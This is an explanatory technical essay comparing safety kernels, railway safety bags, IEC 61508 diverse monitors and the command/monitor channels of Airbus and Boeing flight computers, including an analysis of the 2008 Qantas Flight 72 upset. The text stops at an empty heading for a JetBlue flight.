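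When Knight and colleagues described the plan, the test system was working but they had not yet used it for extensive testing. A fully functional prototype of the surgical device was being demonstrated and evaluated, but they expected it to need a three-dimensional display of the brain before surgeons could use it routinely. Nothing in the Virginia group's accounts indicates that the kernel ever protected a patient or ran on the operating reactor.

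### When the kernel has the wrong information

Suppose a calibration error puts the seed's measured position several millimeters from its true position. The software calculates the currents for the wrong position. The reversal check uses the same position, so it confirms that the currents produce the desired force there, and the kernel allows the movement. Even if both calculations are correct, the force at the seed's true position can be wrong, and the kernel has no second measurement that would expose the error.

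Several other surgical policies depend on the imaging system in the same way. One requires zero current if the system cannot locate the seed during a movement. If the system mistakes a skull marker for the seed, it will report that it has found the seed, and the policy will not take effect. The speed limit of 2.0 millimeters per second also depends on accurate positions, because the software calculates speed from them. The designers could move the imaging software into the kernel, but it is complex, and the kernel would lose the small size that was the reason for trusting it.

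The dose limit raises a different problem, because it depends on history. The kernel has to add up every exposure and detect when one operation ends and the next begins. If it restarted partway through an operation and lost the total, it could allow nearly twice the permitted dose. The limit also interacts with the policy on a lost seed. Once the dose reaches the limit, the kernel must refuse further X-rays, so the imaging system can no longer find the seed. If the seed is moving at the time, the lost-seed policy then requires the currents to go to zero. That may well be the safest outcome, but the designers have to work out this interaction in advance, since neither policy mentions the other.

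In Rushby's terms, the kernel controls the commands to the magnets and the X-ray sources, but not the variables that these policies mention, which are a magnet's position and a patient's exposure. Ammann's kernel had a similar weakness when a short circuit lit the wrong lamp, but the lamp's color normally followed the command. The seed's movement depends on the field, the tissue and the condition of six magnets, so this kernel must rely much more on measurements.

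### Elektra and its safety bag

A railway interlocking controls points and signals to keep trains out of each other's way. For example, it prevents two trains from receiving permission to enter the same stretch of track. Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signaling, began developing its Elektra interlocking in 1985. Kantz and Koza (1995) describe it in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* as having two channels with different designs.

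One channel performs the interlocking. When a signaller requests a route for a train, this channel works out which points to move and which signals to clear. The second channel, the safety bag, checks those commands against its own rules, and a command goes ahead only if it passes. If a fault in the first channel produced a command to clear a signal into an occupied section, a correct rule in the safety bag would block it.

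Elektra also has triplicated computers. If one breaks down, the others can carry on, and the system can restore the failed one without stopping. Identical copies of a program give little protection against a mistake in the program, because they all contain it. The two channels have different designs to protect against that kind of fault.

The first Elektra system went into operation in 1989. Kantz and Koza report that about 15 were in use by 1995, with more on the way. Alcatel delivered one with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels in January 2002, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002), and called it the largest electronic interlocking operating in Austria. Thales' undated product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* also lists Elektra, with two different software channels and the highest safety rating.

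This is a much longer practical record than the Virginia kernel has. It shows that a railway could buy such a system, run it and extend it to large sites. But the number of installations doesn't measure how much the safety bag contributed. That would require knowing how often it blocked dangerous commands, how often it blocked harmless ones, and whether any dangerous commands got past it.

### The cost of writing the rules

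Railway interlocking suits separately written rules. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the requirements for interlocking are well established and that it works with two-valued data, such as whether a signal is on or off. A rule about a signal therefore doesn't need a tolerance of 5 amperes or 5 degrees. Interlocking avoids much of the estimation that the surgical kernel required, although it still depends on correct reports of where the trains are.

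The safety bag also avoids a problem that arises when two programs have to produce the same answer. Bishop gives the example of two trains that need the same track, where stopping either one to let the other pass is equally acceptable. Two correct programs could choose differently, so a system that compares their answers needs some way to make them agree. A safety bag only checks whether the chosen movement is safe, so it can accept either choice.

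Knight and Wika do not say how many hours it took to produce their 42 surgical policies, but someone had to determine how fast a seed may safely travel, how far a current may stray from its predicted value, and how long an X-ray source must rest. These figures applied to one experimental device. A railway can spread the work of writing and checking its basic rules about conflicting routes over many stations, with new data for each track layout. Engineers must still determine each system's rules, even if a generator like Wika's reduces the work of turning them into code.

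Writing the rules separately doesn't guarantee that they are right. Two teams may share a false belief about what is safe, or the team writing the safety bag may forget a rule.

### The safety bag in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including those run by software. In its catalogue of techniques, IEC (2000) defines a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. The monitor is meant only to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". For example, a railway controller could meet this requirement even if it held a train for an hour without reason.

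The safety bag differs from the next technique in the catalogue because it has an independent specification. In that other technique, several teams write programs from one specification and the system compares the results. IEC notes that this comparison does not remove errors in interpreting the specification. A safety bag is meant partly to protect against mistakes in the specification itself.

IEC requires engineers to qualify the safety bag's hardware and software to the appropriate "safety integrity level", the standard's measure of how dependable a safety function must be. If the main computer approaches a hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer must return the system to a safe state. Relying on the main computer is harder to justify, because it has just gone wrong. The clause does not mention Elektra, and the shared name alone cannot establish how much the Austrian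 system influenced the standard.

A second edition, IEC (2010), replaced the first. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide from the training firm Risknowlogy, links the same clause to the term "diverse monitor" and describes a version that runs on the same computer as the program it checks. The guide recommends giving the monitor separate memory, a separate clock and a different programming language, and presents a second computer as the stronger form of independence.

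Its example is a pump that doses a chemical. The main program proposes a flow setting, and the monitor checks that the setting is not too high, has not risen too quickly and is consistent with the measured flow. If all three checks pass, the monitor opens a software "gate" for one cycle so the main program can set the pump. Otherwise it forces the pump off.

The sample code shows how easily a command can bypass such a check. The main program submits a new setting and immediately tests whether the gate is open. If the monitor hasn't run in between, the gate may still be open from the previous setting, and the new one reaches the pump unchecked until the monitor next runs, about 10 milliseconds later. Each setting already carries a sequence number, so the designer could prevent this by making each permission valid for only one number.

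## The command and monitor channels of Airbus flight computers

The flight computers of Airbus airliners compare the results of their command and monitor channels. If the results differ by too much for too long, the computer cuts off its own outputs. A safety bag instead tests a command against separately written rules.

Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), engineers at the French manufacturer Aerospatiale, describe the design in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. The system must not send erroneous signals, and its complete loss must be extremely improbable. A computer that shut down at the slightest sign of error would easily meet the first requirement but make the second harder to meet. Airbus therefore pairs a command channel with a monitor channel inside each computer to stop erroneous signals, and installs five of these computers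 so that another can take over when one shuts itself off.

The autopilot computers of Concorde and earlier Airbus aircraft had command and monitor channels before the A320 entered service in 1988, as Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris note in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. On the A310, digital computers moved the slats, flaps and spoilers, and the crew could cope if those computers failed. Computers controlled every surface on the A320, so the crew could no longer do without them. In his talk *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) named two disruptive features of the A320, its limits on the pilot's authority and its reliance on software for a critical function. The precautions he listed included the "proven architecture" and early tests with pilots on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

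### From the sidestick to the elevator

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The A330 and A340 have three primary computers (PRIMs) and two secondary ones, also called SECs. On each aircraft, all five computers run at the same time. Each controls some of the surfaces and stands by to take over others, and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying safely.

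The two channels of a computer are physically separate. Each has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply and software. Traverse and colleagues regard them as two independent computers that sit side by side only to make maintenance easier.

When the pilot pulls back on the sidestick to raise the nose, the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch) have to move.

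1. Both channels receive the position of the stick and measurements of the aircraft's motion.
2. The command channel treats the stick position as a request for a certain load factor, the vertical acceleration that people on board feel as "g". It compares the request with the measured load factor, calculates an elevator position, and drives the hydraulic actuator toward it.
3. The monitor channel calculates with its own software where the elevator should be. It compares this with the elevator's actual position, which it gets from a sensor.
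4. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the computer checks whether it lasts for a set confirmation time.
5. If it does, the channel that detected the fault opens relays and disconnects the computer's outputs. The monitor channel also switches off a valve on the actuator, which puts the actuator on standby. The computer is now passivated.
6. A working computer continuously transmits a signal that it is healthy. When this signal stops, the next computer in order of priority takes control of the elevator almost at once.

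If the fault is in the actuator, the computer can switch off that actuator and keep working. In addition to the comparison, each channel has a watchdog, and the computer continuously checks that its programs are running their steps in the right order, so a stopped program can be detected before its control surface is out of place.

Each elevator has two actuators. Normally one moves the surface and the other only damps it, which prevents flutter if the first one fails. Changing computers therefore usually means changing the actuator and hydraulic supply too. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, slides for a talk by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004), gives the order as PRIM1 with the green hydraulic circuit, PRIM2 with blue, SEC1 with green and SEC2 with blue. Because the circuits alternate, losing either one still leaves a primary and a secondary computer that can move the surface. On the A340-600, three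 computers would meet the safety objectives for pitch control, but Airbus installed a fourth so that airlines could take off with one not working.

The surface keeps moving while the computer is detecting the fault. The following figures are illustrative. The elevator should be still, but a fault drives it away at 30 degrees per second. The threshold is 2 degrees and the confirmation time is 100 milliseconds. The elevator reaches the threshold after about 67 milliseconds and travels another 3 degrees during the confirmation time. It is therefore 5 degrees out of place when the computer cuts off, 167 milliseconds after the fault began. In general,

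error at cut-off = threshold + (speed of divergence × confirmation time)

The speed of divergence is the speed at which the actual and correct positions move apart. If the elevator should have been moving at 20 degrees per second in the opposite direction, the positions diverge at 50 degrees per second and the error reaches 7 degrees. The relays and the valve also take time to act, and every 10 milliseconds of delay adds 0.3 degrees to the error in the first case. For the elevators, Airbus puts extra sensors on the spool of the servovalve, the sliding part that directs hydraulic fluid to the actuator. The spool moves before the elevator does, so the computer can detect a fault earlier.

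### Choosing the threshold and the confirmation time

Two healthy channels rarely produce exactly the same result, because their sensors are slightly inaccurate, mechanics cannot adjust the linkages perfectly, and the channels do not read their inputs at the same moment. Briere and colleagues say that the limits on their disagreement must be wide enough to prevent unwanted disconnections but tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any fault the computer misses.

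Suppose, for example, that two position sensors are each wrong by 0.3 degrees, the linkage is out by 0.4 degrees, and one channel reads the stick 20 milliseconds after the other. If the pilot's command moves the elevator at 30 degrees per second, the delay adds a difference of 0.6 degrees. In the worst case all the errors add up, and two healthy channels differ by 1.6 degrees while the elevator is moving.

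The table shows what different settings would do in this case, if the movement lasts 200 milliseconds, and in a real runaway at 30 degrees per second.

| Threshold | Confirmation time | Healthy difference of 1.6 degrees for 200 ms | Error at cut-off in a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 50 ms | Disconnects a working computer | 2.5 degrees |
| 1 degree | 300 ms | Stays connected | 10 degrees |
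| 2 degrees | 100 ms | Stays connected | 5 degrees |
| 4 degrees | 100 ms | Stays connected | 7 degrees |

The settings in the first row limit a runaway best, but they would be dangerous because a pilot could lose several working computers when quick control mattered most. A brisk maneuver would disconnect a healthy computer, and the one that took over might well disconnect too, since it would face the same maneuver with the same kind of sensors.

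Wider limits leave more faults undetected. With a threshold of 2 degrees, an elevator that is always 1.5 degrees out of place never triggers a disconnection. The confirmation time can also leave a fault undetected. Suppose a fault swings the elevator back and forth at 30 degrees per second, 3 degrees to each side of its correct position. On each swing, it is beyond the 2-degree threshold for only 67 milliseconds. If the timer restarts whenever the difference falls back below the threshold, the computer never confirms the fault, and the elevator can keep shaking the tail.

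Airbus engineers therefore work out which errors could stay within the limits and assess how each would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads. If the aircraft could not tolerate one of these errors, they would need tighter limits or another way to detect it.

A counter could detect the swinging elevator. Yeh (2005), in *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, a patent application by a Boeing engineer, proposes adding a fixed amount to an error count each time a check finds the difference above the threshold and subtracting another fixed amount each time it is below. The computer reports a fault when the count passes a limit. If it adds 3 and subtracts 1 (again illustrative figures) and checks every 10 milliseconds, each swing adds about 20 and subtracts about 13, so the count keeps rising even though no single excursion lasts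 long enough to trigger a simple timer.

Engineers need simulation to help set these limits. For the A340, Airbus simulated all five computers with the actuators and the aircraft's motion, including time delays, and used the results to define monitoring that would work reliably under realistic conditions. Traverse and colleagues nevertheless report that failure detection has been difficult to fine-tune. A monitor that raises too many alerts burdens the airline, so Airbus tries to tune every monitor correctly before the aircraft enters service.

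### When the monitor itself has failed

A failed command channel tends to be noticeable because it moves a control surface to the wrong position, but a monitor channel can fail without any symptom. If a fault leaves the monitor unable to cut the outputs, the computer keeps flying the aircraft normally, and the fault goes unnoticed until the command channel also fails and the monitor doesn't cut its outputs.

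Under the regulations, a combination of failures with catastrophic consequences must be extremely improbable, which Traverse and colleagues take to mean a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For flight controls, one failure combined with one hidden failure must also not cause a catastrophe, unless very stringent maintenance covers the hidden one.

So it matters how long a monitor fault can stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, that the two fail independently, and that every failure of the command channel causes a runaway. If the monitor passes a complete test every T flight hours, a failure that occurs between tests stays hidden for T/2 hours on average, and

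rate of unchecked runaways ≈ 10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × T/2) per hour

With a test every 10 flight hours, the rate is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, half the permitted figure. With a test every 1,000 hours, the same equipment has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the permitted figure.

Briere and colleagues report that a computer typically tests itself and the devices connected to it when the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day. Airbus also keeps standby computers powered so that it can detect dormant faults before the computers are needed. It generally prefers continuous monitoring in flight to tests during scheduled maintenance, because fewer hidden failures remain when the aircraft leaves the gate. However, the calculation above assumes a complete test, and T is much longer for any part of the monitor that the daily test misses.

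### Four programs where one would do

Airbus used two types of computer to keep one design mistake from disabling all five. On the A320, Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the Motorola 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the Intel 80186. Different teams designed the two types, which have different circuits and functional specifications.

The software also differs between the command and monitor channels, so the A320 has four software packages, two for the ELAC and two for the SEC. Briere and colleagues say that, functionally, one would have been enough. Using different software within each computer guards mainly against a runaway. If both channels ran the same program, one mistake could make them calculate the same wrong position, and the monitor would not detect the error. Using two types of computer guards against a total loss, because a mistake shared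 by the ELACs and SECs could passivate all five computers at once.

Traverse and colleagues say that the command and monitor channels within a computer have hardware of basically the same design. A design fault in a component could therefore affect both channels in the same way, although a component that wears out would normally affect only one.

Sommerville (2004), in *Airbus flight control system*, a set of teaching slides on the A330 and A340, describes different teams using different programming languages for the two channels. Briere and colleagues describe a more automated process for the A340's primary computers. Engineers draw the control laws and system logic in a graphical specification language, and a tool with a separate translator for each channel turns the drawings into code. Programmers write the secondary computers' code by hand so that the primary and secondary computers do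 not both depend on the tool. Having two translators protects against a mistake in either one, but if both work from the same drawing, a mistake in it reaches both channels.

Traverse and colleagues describe two in-service cases where having different types of computer helped. During an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose abnormally. Both ELACs stopped because one batch contained a component that did not quite match the specified temperature range. During an A340 flight, a peculiar hardware failure in a single component disabled the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them. In both cases, the other type of computer was unaffected.

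Both flights had common-cause failures that began in hardware, and both show the benefit of having two types of computer. A fleet with five identical computers might have fared much worse. But neither flight shows a monitor channel catching a software mistake in its command channel, and we cannot conclude from these two flights whether separately written programs fail independently.

Airbus has also found it harder to keep the hardware different. Fewer companies now supply electronic components, and two independent design teams may choose the same part. Traverse and colleagues report that the teams now agree to use different components. The A380, for example, has PowerPC processors in its primary computers and SHARC processors in its secondary ones.

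### Simpler laws for when sensors fail

The normal control laws depend on measurements of the aircraft's speed and motion. These laws have full authority over the control surfaces, so Airbus requires at least two independent sources to agree on the measurements. Most of the measurements come from three air data and inertial reference units, which combine airspeed and altitude measurements with those from gyroscopes and accelerometers.

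If two of the units fail, the computer can no longer compare them, but it may be able to check the remaining unit another way. For example, it can estimate the load factor from the unit's pitch rate and compare the estimate with the reading from a separate accelerometer. Traverse and colleagues say that the pilot can still control the load factor in this state, but the aircraft relies on warnings to keep the pilot within safe limits.

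If all three units are lost, the computers switch to a direct law, in which the stick commands the position of the surface. Moving the stick twice as far moves the surface about twice as far. The ratio depends on the position of the slats and flaps, but the law does not use the aircraft's measured speed or motion, so a false airspeed reading cannot affect it.

Airbus also uses a simple law if the measurements indicate that the aircraft is far outside its largest certified envelope. The normal laws are not designed for such conditions, and the simple law needs only the positions of the stick and the surfaces.

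On the aircraft that Briere and colleagues describe, one type of computer contains the sophisticated control laws and the other contains only the direct ones. This makes the second type simpler and the two types more different. The direct law has fewer ways to go wrong, but the aircraft is not necessarily safer under it, because the pilot has to do much of the work that the normal law did, including staying clear of a stall.

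### Limits on what the pilot can command

Comparing the two channels cannot show whether a maneuver is safe. If the pilot asked for a dangerously steep climb, both channels might correctly calculate the elevator position that would produce it. Airbus deals with this danger separately, through flight-envelope protections in the normal control laws.

The A320's protections limit the load factor to between −1.0 and +2.5 g, the pitch to between 15 degrees nose down and 30 degrees nose up, and the bank to about 65 degrees. They also act against excessive speed and limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large. The computer applies these protections by adding its own orders to the pilot's.

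The protections return the aircraft to its normal range of flight if the pilot lets go of the stick, and keep it at the maximum safe limit if the pilot holds the stick against its stops. Briere and colleagues argue that this lets pilots react faster in an emergency. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or overstressing the wings.

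The protections are closer in purpose to a safety kernel than the monitor channel is, because they enforce explicit limits on what the aircraft may do. But Airbus made them part of the most sophisticated software on board instead of a small, separate component, and they need the same measurements as the rest of the normal laws. The pilot loses them when the system falls back to the direct law, at a time when sensors have failed and the workload is already high. They can also do harm if the computer accepts a wrong measurement, because a protection against stalls can then push the nose down when the aircraft is not about to stall.

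### How the monitor differs from a kernel

A kernel blocks a forbidden command before it reaches the plant, whereas the Airbus monitor stops a surface that is already moving. In the illustrative runaway above, the elevator moved 5 degrees the wrong way before the monitor stopped it. This is acceptable only if the aircraft can withstand the movement, so the safety argument depends on the strength of the tail and the speed of the actuator as well as on the software.

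Unlike a kernel, the monitor can also detect faults of omission in the command channel, because it has its own copy of the control calculation. If the pilot pulls the stick and a faulty command channel does nothing, the elevator position calculated by the monitor diverges from the measured one. The computer then passivates itself, as it would after a fault of commission, and another computer raises the nose.

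That copy also makes the monitor far larger than a kernel such as Ammann's. When the two channels disagree, the computer cannot determine which one is wrong, so a fault in the monitor can passivate a computer whose command channel is working correctly. This is partly why the aircraft needs spare computers.

The channels can also agree on a dangerous command. Sommerville attributes an Airbus runway overrun at Warsaw to the specification, not to a system failure, and comparing the channels could not have detected a problem in the specification. Paired channels also failed to prevent two airliner upsets, in 2008 and 2025.

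The greatest difference is that a kernel lets engineers leave the component it checks unverified, whereas Airbus develops the command channel to the highest standard for civil aviation software (level 1 in the rules that applied to the A320, level A in the later ones). Traverse and colleagues point out that the regulations do not clearly require a system to tolerate its own design errors, unless the manufacturer wants to spend less effort on preventing them. Airbus does not use that option. Briere and colleagues describe dissimilarity as an additional precaution that does not reduce the effort put into software quality.

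Traverse and colleagues report more than 40 million flight hours on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, but throughout that time the monitors were checking programs that engineers had already reviewed, simulated and flight-tested. The aircraft's good record therefore gives little evidence of how well a monitor channel could protect against a poor command channel.

### The three lanes of the Boeing 777

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy as central to the design of Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, covering the computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. The 777 has three primary flight computers, and each contains three computing "lanes" that calculate the same control laws.

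*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that one lane in each computer is the master and sends out the results, while all three lanes compare their outputs. If one lane is wrong, the other two identify it as failed, and the computer can continue with those two. According to FlightGlobal, a second lane failure shuts down the whole computer, presumably because a single lane would have nothing to check it.

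The three computers also compare their commands for each actuator, and each computer selects the middle one. If the commands were 4.0, 4.1 and 12.0 degrees, every computer would send 4.1. Selecting the middle value limits the effect of a wrong command without waiting for a confirmation time, as long as the other two are right.

An Airbus pair has to stop when its channels disagree, whereas a 777 computer can usually continue. This difference matters to airlines as well as pilots. FlightGlobal reports that a 777 can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed. Bartley adds that it can fly for 10 days with two failed lanes in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer failed.

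Bartley calls the lanes "identical", whereas Yeh's patent application says that they have dissimilar processors and compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Both could be true, since FlightGlobal describes different microprocessors performing identical calculations. The differences Yeh lists should help against a fault in one processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the control laws that all the lanes calculate.

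Neither arrangement protects against bad input that every lane accepts. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway discuss a 777 that suffered a serious upset on autopilot while flying from Australia to Malaysia in August 2005. Investigators found that an anomaly allowed the software to use inputs from a sensor already known to be faulty.

The 777 also has a simpler fallback mode. Four separate, mainly analog units, the actuator control electronics, normally convert the primary computers' commands into signals for the actuators. If all three computers fail, or if the pilot selects direct mode with a switch, these units read the pilot's controls directly and move the surfaces. Boeing's direct mode thus bypasses the primary computers, whereas Airbus puts its direct laws in digital computers with command and monitor channels.

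Boeing also treats the pilot differently, with protections that make a dangerous command harder to give but do not prevent it. For example, when the pilot tries to bank past a set angle, the control wheel becomes much heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed the angle. This lets the pilot override a protection that is wrong, but it also allows a mistaken or panicking pilot to exceed the limit.

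The third lane is expensive. In the patent application, Yeh proposes replacing the three lanes in each computer with two dissimilar ones, and using a command lane and a monitor lane in each actuator unit. He calls the three-lane design "fail-operational", meaning it keeps working after such an error, and the two-lane design "fail-passive", meaning it stops without doing harm. The application shows that a Boeing engineer saw merit in an arrangement much like Airbus's, but it does not show that any aircraft uses it.

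Airbus has kept the two channels but separated them physically. Traverse and colleagues describe a plan to divide each primary computer of the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350 into two units, one for each channel. With better self-tests, this could reduce the number of spares an airline needs, because a mechanic would replace only the faulty unit.

Other parts of the system changed more. The A320 had a mechanical back-up for the rudder and horizontal stabilizer, to keep the aircraft flying while the crew restored the computers. On the A380 and A400M, the back-up is electrical. Airbus expects never to need it and does not count it toward certification. With the A380, Airbus also began using mathematical proof. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2005), a later version of the engineers' talk, reports that Airbus proved properties of some of its flight-control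 software and received certification credit for the proofs.

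## Two airliner upsets that paired channels did not prevent

A monitor channel cannot detect a command-channel fault that leads both channels to the same answer. In 2008, a faulty sensor unit on an Airbus A330 sent false data to both channels of the flight computers, and the computers pushed the nose down in level flight. In 2025, an A320 also pitched down without pilot input. Investigators have explained the first event in great detail but have not finished investigating the second.

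### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in its final report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011). One of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into its measurements. The unit's processor was probably putting the label of one measurement on the value of another. The unit marked the false air data as valid, so the crew got no message to switch that data off. The autopilot disconnected, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was not close to a stall or an overspeed.

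Two minutes later, the nose dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4 degrees nose down and descended 690 feet in 23 seconds. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first upset.

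### How the spikes got through

The false values that mattered were for the angle of attack. The A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right, and each sends its reading through a different reference unit. For most measurements, the primary flight computers used the median of the three values. This works less well for the angle of attack because both sensors on the right can be wrong by a similar amount when the aircraft slips sideways, which makes the median wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with a filter to exclude bad readings.

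1. The computer compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one of them differed from the median by more than a threshold for over 1 second, the computer rejected all air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as reading 1 or 2 crossed a threshold, the computer stopped using both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took the average of whatever sensors 1 and 2 were then reading. For this one sample, it neither compared the readings with the third sensor nor limited how far the value could jump.
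4. After that sample, it returned to normal and again limited how fast the value could change.

The third step left a gap. The table shows how the filter would handle different faults in sensor 1. It uses the figures from Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, a true angle of attack of 2.3 degrees and a false reading of 50.6 degrees.

| Fault in sensor 1 | Angle of attack used after the 1.2 seconds |
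|---|---|
| One short spike | 2.3 degrees |
| Several spikes, all over within 1.2 seconds | 2.3 degrees |
| A false reading that stays | 2.3 degrees, because the computer has already rejected the unit and uses sensors 2 and 3 |
| A spike shorter than 1 second, and another one present 1.2 seconds after the first began | (50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees |

The simulated elevator movement matched the flight recorder data if the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold. When that spike ended, the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to keep false values out, let the value fall back only gradually. The false value therefore persisted, and the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

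Such timing was rare. The same unit had developed the same fault on the same aircraft in September 2006. It set off false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. Even on Flight 72, the filter removed almost all of the spikes.

### A harmful command from protective functions

Two functions responded to the false 26 degrees. The high angle-of-attack protection, which pushes the nose down to prevent a stall, moved the elevators 4 degrees. The other 6 degrees came from anti pitch-up compensation, which counters the aircraft's tendency to raise its nose at high speed and high angle of attack. The combined 10 degrees was close to the most that the two functions could command. While they were active, the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

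Both functions did what their designers intended for an aircraft at an angle of attack of 26 degrees. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to "alternate law", a reduced set of control laws without the high angle-of-attack protection. With a true angle of 2.3 degrees, a second spike of more than 57.7 degrees would have raised the average above 30 and left only the 6 degrees of compensation.

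### What the comparison between channels did

The command and monitor channels had separately written software but a single specification, which included the filter. Each channel collected the readings from all three units separately, so both received the same spikes, and both applied the same 1.2-second rule to them. Two programs that followed the specification perfectly could still produce the same dangerous command.

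The comparison tripped during the upset because the two channels read their inputs at different moments. Neither had identified the reading as false, but one accepted the spike a little before the other, so their values differed as they fell back toward normal. This put the elevator far enough from the position the monitor channel had calculated, for long enough, to register as a fault, and primary computer 1 lost control of the elevators. According to the ATSB, this happened about two seconds after the pitch-down began, by which time the false command was over or nearly over.

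Primary computer 2 took over the elevators. Computer 3 briefly calculated the commands, but its channels also disagreed, and computer 2 took over that task too. All three computers used the same algorithm for the angle of attack, so computer 2 had the same gap in its filter as the computer it replaced, which had no hardware fault. When more spikes arrived with the timing that exposed this gap, computer 2 commanded the second pitch-down.

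The comparisons did help to limit the second upset by disabling functions one after another, though people had already hit the ceiling by then. Computer 2 tripped, then computer 3 tripped again, which left no primary computer able to run the normal control laws. The aircraft reverted to alternate law during the second pitch-down, which removed the high angle-of-attack protection and left about 6 degrees of elevator movement instead of 10. The ATSB expected the accumulated faults to prevent further pitch-downs as large as the first.

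### Why the safety assessment missed it

The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, originally used the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which has no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, both sensors on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Engineers redesigned the algorithm to deal with this. They judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest the aircraft could safely use an old value while maneuvering, so they made the computer take a fresh one before starting another hold, which created the gap.

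Airbus's safety assessment had listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, which is very close to what happened on Flight 72. It identified one cause, two sensor units sending wrong data at the same time, and put the probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The engineers had considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the algorithm could cope with any fault in one unit. They knew that spikes occurred, though in their experience very few occurred on any one flight. The units' manufacturer had not included repeated, undetected spikes in its own failure analysis.

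The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the gap by working through every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between them. That would be a very large task for a whole flight control system, but it is more reasonable for one small change.

The investigators also name checks that would have prevented the upset or reduced its effect, such as limits on how fast each reading may change, or a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. A rise from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between two samples 40 milliseconds apart would require the angle to change by more than 1,200 degrees per second, which no airliner can do. Such a check resembles the railway safety bag and can expose a false input that two copies of the calculation would both accept. Each extra check also adds complexity and can introduce new errors, so designers need a reason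 to include it, and nobody at Airbus had seen a reason to include this one in 1991.

### The repair

Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for crews. If the aircraft reported a fault in the inertial part of a reference unit, they were to switch off the unit's air data as well. On 27 December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. The crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds, and no pitch-down occurred.

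Airbus permanently corrected the shared specification with a new algorithm, which the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes. It still averages sensors 1 and 2, but without the 1.2-second hold. The computers make additional checks on the consistency of the three readings, and they reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack oscillates. Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009, and during 2011 the European regulator certified the new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models. The manufacturer of the reference units, which were the source of the shared input, also undertook to improve their self-tests.

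The original trigger remains unknown. Investigators thought it unlikely to be a software bug, vibration or electromagnetic interference. They could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had disturbed one of the unit's chips.

### One event in 28 million flight hours

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which one unit's false data had moved the elevators. The ATSB calculated a rate of less than

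1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies only to "catastrophic" failures. The certification guidance allows up to 10⁻⁷ "hazardous" failures per hour, which may seriously injure a small proportion of the people on board. The investigators classed the upset as hazardous, partly because the protective functions were more restricted near the ground. Below 500 feet, for example, the high angle-of-attack protection waited 2 seconds before acting, so the computers would reject a false reading, which took 1 second, before the protection responded. Under this classification, the aircraft met the requirement even with the gap in its filter.

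This official figure rests on a single event, so it is not very precise. If the true rate were 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the limit, there would be a 5% chance of seeing at most one such event in 28 million hours. Airbus had also set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for this failure. At that rate, the chance of one or more events in 28 million hours would be about 3%, so the design very probably missed the target.

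The figure shows how often this particular failure got through. It does not include the times a monitor channel stopped a real fault in its command channel, which we would need to know to judge what the pairing achieves.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

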